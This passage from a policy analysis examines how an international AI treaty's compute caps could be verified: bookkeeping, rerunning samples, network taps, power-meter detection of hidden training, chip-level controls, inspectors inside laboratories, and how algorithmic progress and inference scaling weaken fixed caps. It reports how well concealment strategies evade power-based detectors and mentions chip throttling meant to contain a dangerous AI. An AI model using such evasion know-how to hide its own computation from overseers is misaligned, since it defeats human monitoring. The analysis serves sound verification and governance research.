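In the simplest check, inspectors who know how many chips a site holds calculate how much computing it could have done and subtract the declared jobs. Baker and colleagues would look for jobs that ran more slowly than they should have and for chips that used more power than the jobs required. Inspectors need a description of a job to judge how fast it should run, and that description could reveal how efficiently a laboratory works. Data centers already keep records of this kind, but researchers cannot yet accurately predict how fast a job should run or how much power it should use.

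Small accounting errors can hide a lot of computing at large sites. If inspectors can account for a site's computing only to within 5 percent, a site with 100,000 H100s could hide the equivalent of 5,000 chips. At the speed assumed in the previous section, those chips could reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in under five days and 10²⁵ in about six and a half weeks, but 10²⁷ would take nearly 13 years. Rough accounting could therefore be enough to protect the highest caps at a single site. Fifty such sites could hide the equivalent of 250,000 chips, which could reach 10²⁷ in about three months if the sites could secretly work together.

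Electricity bills would not be enough to show whether a data center's declaration is true. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) tested one model of chip and found that total power use limits hidden computing only loosely, partly because some operations use much less energy than others. The most efficient ones it measured used about half a trillionth of a joule each. At that rate, 10²⁴ operations would take about 140 megawatt-hours, which a 100 MW data center uses in about an hour and a half. Real training would use more, since the figure comes from chips doing arithmetic on zeros, but even several times that amount would be only around 1 percent of the site's monthly consumption.

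Baker and colleagues accept that external measurements suit rules that can tolerate a small undeclared share. Reducing the error might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of sensors.

### Rerunning samples of declared work

Bookkeeping cannot prove that a site ran the job it declared. Inspectors could check whether it did by randomly choosing short stretches of the declared training or inference, repeating them on a cluster that both sides trust, and comparing the results. The site would have to keep enough data, code and intermediate results for inspectors to repeat any stretch.

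Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of catching a site that falsified one record in a thousand, however many records it has. If each record covered the same amount of computing, one in a thousand at a 100,000-chip site would represent the work of 100 chips, which would need 230 days to reach MIRI's low cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Sampling could therefore protect even a cap that low. But the same number of checks would have only about a 27 percent chance of catching a site that falsified one record in 10,000.

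These figures assume that a rerun always exposes a false record. But the same AI job can produce slightly different numbers each time, so inspectors would have to allow for some mismatch. Baker and colleagues also warn that a violator might fabricate plausible results for work it never did. Researchers have proposed tests for this, but Baker and colleagues still list better tests as an unsolved problem.

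Rerunning also requires more sensitive information than any other technical check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that inspectors' computers would need access to code, which governments might one day guard as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons. Baker and colleagues describe a trusted cluster in which the inspecting side would supply and guard the computers, while the inspected side would control everything that left the building. In 2025 they listed such clusters among the things still to be built.

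### Recording what enters and leaves

Rerunning can check only the work a site has recorded. The network taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose would help check unrecorded work by recording short codes for all the data crossing the site's boundary. The site's owner could check that inspectors received only those codes.

The taps are meant to stop the results of a secret job from leaving through the tapped cables, but they would not stop a site from running the job. The design assumes that guards and cameras already prevent people from carrying results out or installing other connections, and it does not cover how to do that. It also leaves open how inspectors would decide whether a recorded job was legal.

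Cankaya and colleagues designed the device for sites with 100,000 chips or more, but nobody has built it. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. A government could easily afford that, and a pilot would show whether the taps can keep up with a real data center's traffic.

### What a power meter can detect

Inspectors could own the power meter, so they would not have to trust the site's chips or staff. A power record contains no code or model parameters, but a rival might use it to work out when a laboratory was training a model.

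The first tests used individual chips. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, separated training from inference and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on one Nvidia H200. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used readings from sensors inside nine types of chip. Its accuracy was 98.2 percent, but fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised jobs, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. A site's operator could also falsify readings from its own chips' sensors.

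In a treaty, meters would more likely be installed where power enters a rack or a building. Kimpson and colleagues tested this setup in October 2026 by simulating a data center that declared inference as its main job but secretly trained a model instead. When many chips train one model, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. The software looks for this rhythm with a meter that takes at least two readings a second.

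When the operator did not try to hide training, the software recognized it in at least 96 percent of five-minute recordings and raised false alarms in 1 percent of recordings of permitted work. Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight concealment strategies at 46 settings, and the software still caught at least 95 percent of runs at 43 of those settings. The strongest concealment they found hid training in 73 percent of five-minute recordings, but inspectors can watch for much longer.

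| Time watched | Runs caught, strongest concealment | Runs caught, next strongest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 44% | 68% |
| 6 hours | 75% | 100% |
| 24 hours | 87% | 100% |
| Extra computing needed for an equally good model | 93% | 267% |

Most disguised runs were caught within a day, while a large training run lasts for weeks or months. Runs with the strongest concealment escaped detection about one time in seven. Monitoring them for longer would not have helped much, because 25 of the 200 runs in that test gave so little evidence that the software would probably never have flagged them. The 87 percent detection rate is also an average over runs chosen at random. A government that studied the detector could try to design its run to resemble the ones that escaped, so the rate against a well-prepared state might be lower.

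The 93 percent penalty protects high caps much better than low ones. At the speed assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips would take about 45 days instead of 23, a delay a state could easily accept. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP on 100,000 chips would take nearly 15 months instead of under eight, giving inspectors and informants about twice as long to discover it. In the main tests, the training job used 90 percent of the simulated site's AI power. A thousand chips would be only 1 percent of a 100,000-chip site, so inspectors would need meters on individual racks or some other check to find a run that small.

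There were only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of permitted work. At that rate, inspectors running a new one-day test every day at 1,000 sites would get one or two false alarms a day. They could respond by rerunning samples of that day's work, which would be much easier than visiting every site.

The simulation may not include everything that would cause alarms at a real site. The software detects a rhythm, and some permitted work, such as inference on large batches of requests, has a similar one. The software would also detect small training runs that the rules allowed, but it could not measure their size. A power meter is therefore most useful at a site that has declared no training.

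Nobody has tried the method at a working data center. Companies keep measurements of whole facilities private, so Kimpson and colleagues simulated them and have not compared their model of inference with real power records. Batteries, cooling systems and power supplies could change the meter's readings. They measured the 93 percent penalty on one chip, using an AI model with only 30 million parameters, and it fell to 81 percent when they adjusted the training settings for each side. They don't know whether the penalty would hold for a frontier model. They plan to test many real chips with an external meter but do not yet have the hardware.

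Some earlier studies used recordings of only a few seconds, too short to show how well a detector would work as a continuous monitor. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses 62 recordings of real chips, totaling 23.4 hours and including several kinds of attempted concealment. But its tests still use a small model, and they cannot show how a determined government would behave after months of studying the equipment.

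### Controls built into chips

Chips could also keep records of their own work. A feature called secure boot restricts a chip to approved basic software, which could sign a certificate showing which code and data produced a model. Baker and colleagues think such records could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any check, because inspectors would not have to infer the computation from outside. A related feature, confidential computing, could let a rival run a test on secret data and see only the result.

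Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of confidential computing. The UK AI Security Institute has used some of these features to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. This shows that the basic idea works when the parties cooperate.

A treaty would need security features that could also withstand the government that controls the chips, and MIRI notes that today's chips aren't designed for that. Intel reported that 55 flaws were found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such features. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after making the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

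Location checks on chips are the closest to being ready. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) says manufacturers could add them with a software update that estimates distance from how long a signal takes to arrive. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on advanced AI chips exported from the United States, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. Such checks could help show that a chip was still at its declared site, but not what it was computing there.

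Measuring computing directly is further from being ready. H100s already contain counters that track their operations, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports no working prototypes of a meter that a treaty could rely on. Chips that restrict themselves are also at an early stage. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) reports slowing AI work by up to 80 percent by limiting a chip's memory system, but only in simulation. Ma and Forzani designed the controls mainly to contain a dangerous AI system. In a treaty, such controls could let one country cripple another's computers, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use.

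Even good built-in controls would take years to cover most chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) expects full versions to go mainly into new chips, while older chips run for years with few or no guarantees. If total computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chips made before the change would supply 40 percent of it after one year and 16 percent after two. But those chips would still exist, and the estimated 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 are 500 times what a violator would need to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in under eight months. An agreement would therefore need other checks to begin with, which built-in controls could later strengthen.

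### Inspectors inside the laboratory

Human inspectors could start much sooner because counting chips and installing cameras requires permission to enter but no new technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes giving them far more access through whole-lab inspection, with American and Chinese inspectors working inside each other's leading AI companies. They could enter offices and data centers, question employees, and read staff messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They would see about as much as a company's head of security but could not change anything. The essay says this would be fairly easy to arrange because companies already log their experiments, and most also record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could use AI systems to search this material for possible violations.

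Inspectors with this access could check compliance with rules that can't be enforced by metering alone. They could identify the jobs using the most compute and find out whether their purpose was to make AI more capable. They could limit how long AI agents work without supervision, or compare a model before and after post-training and block its release if it had improved too much. Governments could then permit training for medicine or safety while restricting training that helps AI carry out AI research. But foreign inspectors would have as much trouble as domestic regulators telling safety research from capability research, and any disputed case could turn into a diplomatic conflict.

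AI Frontiers expects inspectors to make unapproved training extremely difficult to hide, but it gives no detection rate, and nobody has tested such inspections between rival states. The inspected company would supply the logs, and a government that ordered a violation could also order the company to alter them. Many employees might have to cooperate in the violation, since Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But a secret project could use a much smaller team, and an even smaller one if AI systems did more of the research. Even on-site inspectors would therefore benefit from meters and taps that the company does not control, because they could check the logs against those readings.

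The proposal's main drawback is that each country would give its rival a close view of its best AI research. AI Frontiers argues that little would change, because employees already move between companies and publish their findings, and governments can bribe staff or break into networks. IFP's estimate of China's lag gives this some support, since the difference in compute can explain the whole American lead without any secret methods. But inspectors could read complete, current work, while spies usually get fragments. If the agreement collapsed, neither country could take back what the other had learned.

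AI Frontiers also points out that American and Russian inspectors spent more than two decades visiting each other's bases to count nuclear warheads. This is good evidence that rivals will accept inspectors at sensitive sites. It is much weaker evidence that they will let inspectors read everything, because reading a laboratory's code, unlike counting warheads, could teach a rival how to build what is being inspected.

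Governments could limit how much sensitive information inspectors see. Baker and colleagues describe a range of options, from telling auditors only whether a site passed to letting them see every intermediate result. They also suggest hiring citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. AI auditors might eventually review some of the evidence, since their memory can be wiped afterward, but it is unclear when they will be reliable enough. If evidence was ambiguous, inspectors could first ask for an explanation, then investigate one part of the site, and demand wider access or a temporary pause only if doubts remained.

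That gradual approach works best when meters, taps and trusted clusters can provide the first evidence. Until then, governments would have to choose between showing inspectors a great deal and accepting much weaker checks. AI Frontiers argues that whole-lab inspection could support many years of delay while engineers developed better equipment. The two governments would then expose the most at the start, when they had the least reason to trust each other. A trial within one country, using the outside evaluators Anthropic has begun to admit, could help by establishing how much inspectors need to read before any arrive from a rival country.

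## Does algorithmic progress make a fixed compute cap useless?

Meters, inspectors and chip records could show that a training run stayed under a compute cap, but a run of the same size produces a more capable model each year because researchers find better algorithms and prepare better data.

If the computing needed for a capability falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take 10²⁴ / rᵗ after t years. MIRI's agreement bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires no permission below 10²², so the capability escapes monitoring once the requirement has fallen a hundredfold. That happens when rᵗ = 100, or t = ln(100) / ln(r). If r is 3, t is 4.605 / 1.099, or about 4.2 years. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, could then reach the capability in about two weeks at the speed assumed for hidden sites.

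### How fast the requirement falls

The best-known estimate of r comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They fitted a formula to results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 to separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. The computing needed to reach a given score at predicting text halved about every eight months, a fall of roughly 3x a year. The study covered only pre-training, and its data end before developers began training models to reason at length. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other estimates close to this one, including Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4x a year.

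Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability more broadly by combining 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale for 179 models. To isolate the effect of extra computing, they compared models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same recipe. They had enough data for only three such families, all Meta's Llama models. Their central estimate of algorithmic progress is 6x a year, but the separate estimates from the three families are 5x, 4x and 20x, and the full range is 1x to 50x.

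MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match a capability falls once a model has reached it. For each of 12 levels on an index of benchmark scores, it tracks the smallest training run that had reached that level by each date. The compute needed fell by a median of 16x a year across the levels, and by a weighted average of about 60x. The data cover models from 2023 to 2025 and include gains from post-training.

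| Fall per year | Source | What it measures | Time to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, pre-training only | 4.2 years |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmarks, without distilled models | 2.6 years |
| 16x | MIRI, median | Catching up with an earlier model | 1.7 years |
| 60x | MIRI, weighted average | Catching up with an earlier model | 1.1 years |

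Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author worked on the 2024 study, compares these estimates and gives a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80 percent chance that the rate is between 2x and 50x. The same formula gives two years at 10x, 1.2 years at 50x and 6.6 years at 2x. The essay calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", mainly because developers rarely publish how much computing they used. One critic has argued that the 2024 study's growth rate could be as much as nine times too high.

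### Which rate matters for a treaty

Catching up is faster than advancing the frontier, partly because of distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the computing. But distillation doesn't help a developer go beyond the best existing model, because there is no stronger model to learn from.

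The right rate therefore depends on what a violator is trying to build. A violator trying to reproduce a model that existed when a halt began could learn from that model, so 16x or even 60x a year might apply. For a model more capable than any in existence, 3x to 6x is probably a better guide. The shortest times in the table are a serious problem for stopping the spread of today's best abilities, but they are probably too short for a small cluster to produce superintelligence.

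The highest rates are the least reliable. MIRI's results for individual capability levels range from 2x to about 30,000x a year. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took this spread as a sign that the method doesn't work. The commenter added that two of the models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had used unusually large amounts of compute for what they could do. Without those two, the weighted average fell from 57x to 44x, while the median stayed at 16x. The post's overall estimate is 20x, with an 80 percent range of 2x to 200x.

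The critic still accepted that 3x was too low for catching up, and forecast that the computing needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026. The post's author also thought this quite likely. But the critic warned that such test scores overstate real progress, since newer models are more likely to have been trained for the tests.

A fixed cap would still slow AI down at any of these rates. On the 2025 study's scale, the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues estimate that if training compute stayed the same, better methods would add about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. At 0.3 units a year, an improvement like the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 would take nearly two years instead of one. This delay would be useful, but much shorter than the decades that MIRI's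 halt might need to last.

### Sudden jumps

The formula assumes steady progress, but a single discovery can reduce the requirement all at once. The largest known example is the transformer, the 2017 design that nearly all current language models use. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it cut the computing needed for the same performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

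If researchers made a similar discovery on the first day of a treaty, and other progress continued at 3x a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in 2.4 years instead of 4.2. With a discovery at the top of the interval, it would take less than nine months.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that a few such changes account for most of the progress. They trained small transformers with and without various improvements, and compared them with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. Most of the improvements cut the computing needed by less than half. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was much larger and grew with the size of the run. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

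Extended to the largest training runs of 2023, these trends imply a total gain since 2012 of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1x a year. The transformer and a better rule for dividing computing between a model's size and its training data account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. At 2.1x a year, the fall to 10²² would take about 6.2 years, but few individual years match that average. Governments might see several years of small refinements and then lose most of their safety margin to a single discovery.

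The same results are somewhat reassuring, because if the best methods help small runs less than large ones, the last part of the fall toward 10²² could take longer than the formula predicts. Ho and colleagues also cautioned in 2024 that they had no compelling evidence that very small models could match much larger ones by using every modern method.

### Lowering the cap each year

Governments could lower the cap as methods improve. Scher and colleagues would allow changes to their thresholds after the agreement takes effect. To keep the permitted capability constant, the cap would have to fall by the same factor r each year. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that the cap must fall. However, a lower cap makes hidden sites harder to find.

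As algorithms improve, governments would soon have to lower the highest caps so far that a site able to break them within a year might be too small for satellites to find. Satellites reliably detect sites down to about 10,000 H100s, which at the speed assumed earlier perform roughly 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. If the compute requirement fell 3x a year, governments would have to lower a cap of 10²⁷ operations to that level within about 20 months. At 6x a year, they would have to do so within about 12 months.

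MIRI's cap starts far below that level, so lowering it would soon affect ordinary people. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities follows from the training cap, and if both fell a hundredfold, the new limit would be 0.16 of an H100. By MIRI's comparison, that equals about 0.5 to 1.6 home computers. If the caps fell threefold each year, they would reach that point in 4.2 years, and inspectors would have to treat anyone with a good gaming computer as a possible violator.

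Chip tracking would withstand algorithmic progress better than a fixed cap would, because monitors can follow each new chip from the factory whatever the cap is. But chips that had already escaped tracking would become more dangerous every year. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a thousand hidden chips could achieve after three years what 27,000 could at the start, provided that their owner had access to the new methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that monitoring must either cover more chips over time or cover a great many from the beginning.

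Governments would also have to agree on how fast to lower the cap. After three years, a cap that started at 10²⁴ would be about 3.7 × 10²² if negotiators believed r was 3, and 2.4 × 10²⁰ if they believed it was 16. Present evidence could not settle a dispute between those estimates, and under MIRI's agreement the United States and China would both have to approve the change. Agreeing on a schedule in advance would avoid yearly disputes, but the schedule could not account for an unexpected advance like the transformer.

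### Restricting the research

Governments could instead try to reduce r by banning research that improves AI methods, as MIRI's agreement would. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such a ban or make compliance more likely.

| Target | Number | Examples | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblower rewards, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Research needs few chips and leaves little physical evidence |
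| Declared organizations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code, advance registration of research plans | Inspectors must be sure that they see all the work |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, scanning inference for banned research | Hidden chips escape these checks |
| Spread of dangerous tools and knowledge | 3 | Preventing AI models that can do AI research from being built or copied | Company security is unlikely to stop a well-funded state |

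Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against covert projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission is a model for rewards. It gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could also offer asylum to informants and their families. The precedent for inspections is weaker. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, but none has ever done so.

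One of the most promising checks relies on a violator's need for large clusters. A secret team could discover a better algorithm on a few chips, but it would need far more computing to train a powerful model. If nearly all large clusters were monitored, inspectors could check the code of each training run on them for unfamiliar methods. The team would then have to rely on its hidden chips. This protection weakens as methods improve, because a sufficiently good algorithm would not need a large cluster.

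The research itself is much harder to find. A study cited by Scher found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less than eight H100-equivalents. MIRI's agreement would let anyone own twice that much without monitoring, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters. Inspectors would therefore have little chance of noticing these experiments, even if a ban made them illegal.

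Better training data could also weaken a fixed compute cap. Epoch AI suspects that most of the measured progress comes from better data rather than new algorithms. It notes that gains of 10x a year would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, which seems far too much given their modest differences in design. Scher would let an agreement restrict data as well, for instance by limiting how much training data AI models may generate. But inspectors would first need a reliable way to prove which data a developer had used, and existing methods need more research.

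### How much a ban would slow progress

MIRI's hope of tracking the researchers depends on who counts as one. Scher and colleagues' estimates range from thousands, if only the technical staff of leading AI companies count, to tens of millions, if every software engineer does. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable figure. That seems right for people who can advance the frontier today, but many more could apply a published or leaked method.

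A research ban would also deter people nobody was monitoring. Companies would stop investing in illegal research, and most scientists would not risk prison for it. Scher guesses that total research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this estimate speculative.

Even the upper end of that guess would make a large difference. If effort fell to 10 percent and progress slowed in proportion, the 4.2 years at 3x a year would become 42, and the 1.7 years at 16x would become 17. Progress might slow less than that, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas. If the rate of progress were proportional to the square root of effort, the times would be about 13 years and 5 years. Nobody has measured which assumption is more accurate, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave the effect of research bans to future work.

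All of these estimates assume that people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time an agreement takes effect. A violator would then need chips but few experts, so fewer people could be interviewed or become informants. Small models that can run on home computers would be especially hard to control. Governments could monitor AI systems more closely than people without raising the same objections about rights, but only on chips they knew about. A research ban is therefore much more likely to work if it begins before AI systems can do the research without people.

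### Whether a halt would slow research by itself

A compute cap might slow algorithmic progress even without a ban on research. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing, including legal ones, may slow it substantially. If the most important improvements help large training runs most, a developer who can't make larger runs gains less from them. Researchers may also miss a major discovery because it looks unimpressive in a small experiment. Staff at AI companies also report that many ideas work well in small tests but fail at larger sizes.

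At very small scales, progress seems to have been slow. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithmic improvements from 2012 to 2023 may have reduced the compute needed for the same performance by only about 20-fold, or 1.3x a year. At that rate, a hundredfold reduction would take about 17 years. But a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP is a hundred million times smaller than MIRI's cap, so this estimate is little evidence of what developers could achieve just below the cap.

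Their experiments were also small. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the conclusions about 2023 depend on extrapolating the trends by about five orders of magnitude. The experiments didn't test the effect of better data or cover the recent gains from training models to reason. Epoch AI finds the argument plausible but points out that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data probably explains more easily. Companies that run large experiments may know how much their research depends on those experiments, but they haven't published enough to settle the question.

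How much a cap slows research would also depend on the plan. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would let researchers test new methods in runs of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, so it would probably slow discovery very little. A cap of 10²⁴ would rule out those tests but still allow experiments a thousand times larger than 10²¹ FLOP, which was enough for about half of the innovations Scher cites. MIRI's agreement would restrict research much more, because it also bans unapproved methods in monitored runs and puts most chips under inspection.

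Epoch AI suggests repeating the experiments with much more compute and studying what happens when researchers run short of it. Governments could pay for both studies before choosing a cap, and the results would help them decide how quickly to lower it.

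## Can capability grow through inference and post-training under a training cap?

Even a cap that fell every year would restrict only the computing used for training. A developer could obey it and still get more from an existing model by letting it work longer on each task or by training it a little further. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined the compute thresholds of the European Union, the United Kingdom and an American order that has since been revoked, and found that none covers inference.

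Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024, write out many intermediate steps before they answer. This helps them break a problem down and correct their mistakes. Developers can also run a model many times on one question and keep the best answer. Both methods use more inference compute and add little or nothing to training compute.

### How much training inference can replace

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimated that a developer could get similar results with a tenth of the training compute by using roughly 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) uses a rule of thumb in which ten times as much inference compute is worth about five times as much pre-training compute.

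Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked these estimates against recent models during a fellowship at MIRI. To score 70 percent on a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but the token counts differ by only 14-fold. The difference in inference compute may be smaller still, because models trained with less compute are often smaller and need fewer operations per token.

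| Estimate | Extra inference for a 10²⁴ model to match a 10²⁵ model | To match a 10²⁷ model |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson | 10 to 100 times | 1,000 to 1 million times |
| Ord | 27 times | 19,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, stated rate | 25 times | 16,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, token counts | 14 times | 3,000 times |

The last column extends each rate, but real models would probably stop improving before reaching those values. Ord suggests that a 10²⁴ model might perform like a 10²⁷ one, but he warns that many techniques reach a plateau beyond which no amount of inference helps. Ruiloba Portilla found such plateaus in every period studied, and also found that models with more training scored higher at any inference budget. In many cases, the trade between training and inference compute spans a few orders of magnitude at most, according to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*.

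A gain equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute therefore seems realistic, but a thousandfold gain does not. Even a tenfold gain would use up as much of the safety margin in MIRI's cap as about two years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year.

The plateaus can also move, since the number of tokens that models can use before they stop improving has generally grown. OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much computing as its smallest reasoning model. A ban on AI research might slow this growth, but MIRI's agreement would leave a gap because its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes those that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting.

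Extra inference helps most when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, or when the task would take a person a long time. It also seems to help larger models more on hard tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one with nine times the training compute of the other. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. A training cap may therefore limit capability most on the hardest tasks, though two models are weak evidence for that.

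### GPT-6 Astra on different budgets

Newer tests show how much a model's results can depend on how people run it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. It must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and four other models solved none.

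Epoch AI then gave Astra larger budgets, repeated many attempts and varied the setup. Astra solved three more problems, at $363 to $1,384 per solution, all above the original $300 limit. But total spending rose elevenfold, to over $220,000, while the number of solved problems rose only from two to five. Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed. The extra attempts followed no fixed protocol, so they can't establish a precise rate of return, but they fit the pattern of diminishing returns. The other models' failure with the same $300 suggests that training mattered more than the budget.

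Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 solved problems by October 29, many of them from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. AI companies disclose little about how much inference such results take. However, OpenAI estimated that the tokens for ten open problems solved by an internal version of Astra would cost roughly $2,000 in total, according to thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

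Better software around a model can also raise its performance. The ARC-AGI-3 test requires a model to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent for about $26,000 in the standard setup, where it can carry forward only the notes it writes. With a setup that preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, it scored 99.9 percent for about $19,000. The software change raised the score without more training or more spending on inference, so a limit on either kind of computing would not have covered it.

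### Turning inference into training data

Developers can also feed the products of inference back into training, as DeepMind did with its Go program AlphaGo Zero. The program began with a model that estimated from a board position which moves were good and who would win. It played 25,000 games against itself, running the model thousands of times to search ahead through possible moves. This search found better moves than the model could find by itself, but it was slow and took a lot of computation. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the results of the search directly. The improved model made the next round of searching stronger, and DeepMind repeated the process.

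A developer would let a language model reason at length, keep its best answers and train the next model on them. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 partly on data from many runs of its predecessor, o1. The method is most promising for mathematics and programming, where a computer can reject wrong answers. It is less clear how far it could go in fields without such a check.

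Ruiloba Portilla could not observe this loop in public data but found that the conditions for it exist. Developers increasingly train small models on large amounts of data, which makes the models cheap to run. The cost of reaching a given score on one collection of tests has fallen by a median of 73-fold a year, though other ways of averaging the same data give figures from 27-fold to about 32,000-fold.

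A plain training cap would count each round of training but not the inference that produced the training data. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues for including inference in any measure of what a model can do, as Aguirre's plan does. Ord sees a serious problem with this, because a training threshold separates dangerous models from harmless ones, but if inference counted too, the same model could be legal for one user and illegal for another who ran it longer. He suggests a lower training threshold for models that have learned to benefit from heavy inference, though he admits this would complicate the rules.

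Under MIRI's agreement, the list of approved methods for runs above 10²² FLOP would also cover ways of generating data. Inspectors could therefore stop the loop at a declared site, but they would have no authority over smaller runs and could not see hidden ones.

### Does a dangerous model already exist?

All of this matters much more if someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI development. Scher and colleagues concede that governments would then have to control inference as well as training. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) goes further and warns that controlling dangerous AI after its release "may not be possible at all."

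The models of 2026 have arguably met the condition about AI development, or soon will. Bloom, the mathematician who chose the Erdős problems, included only those whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 percent of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. An AI that can do original mathematics and learn unfamiliar rules quickly might also find better training algorithms, and earlier evidence suggests that many such discoveries need only a few chips.

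The case against is that both tests are narrow. Astra failed to solve most of the Erdős problems even with larger budgets. AI research also rarely has anything like Lean, which can immediately check whether a model has succeeded. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real work, and doesn't claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence. Scher wrote in June 2026 that people remained important in AI research, though he expected this to change within several years. The AI Futures Project's forecasts also still put full automation of AI research in the future.

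Neither test measures whether a model could cause a catastrophe. A safety test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but Scher says nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Inference makes that limit harder to establish. Astra scored 17.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with low reasoning effort in the standard setup, so an examiner who tested it only that way would have badly underestimated it.

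Public evidence doesn't show that either condition has been met, but Astra is close enough to meeting the one about AI development that negotiators should not rely on a training cap alone. By the time they had proof, the dangerous model would already exist, and its developer might already have released it.

### Why inference needs few chips

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. A small group of chips can run a trained model independently, so an owner can easily spread the work across many locations.

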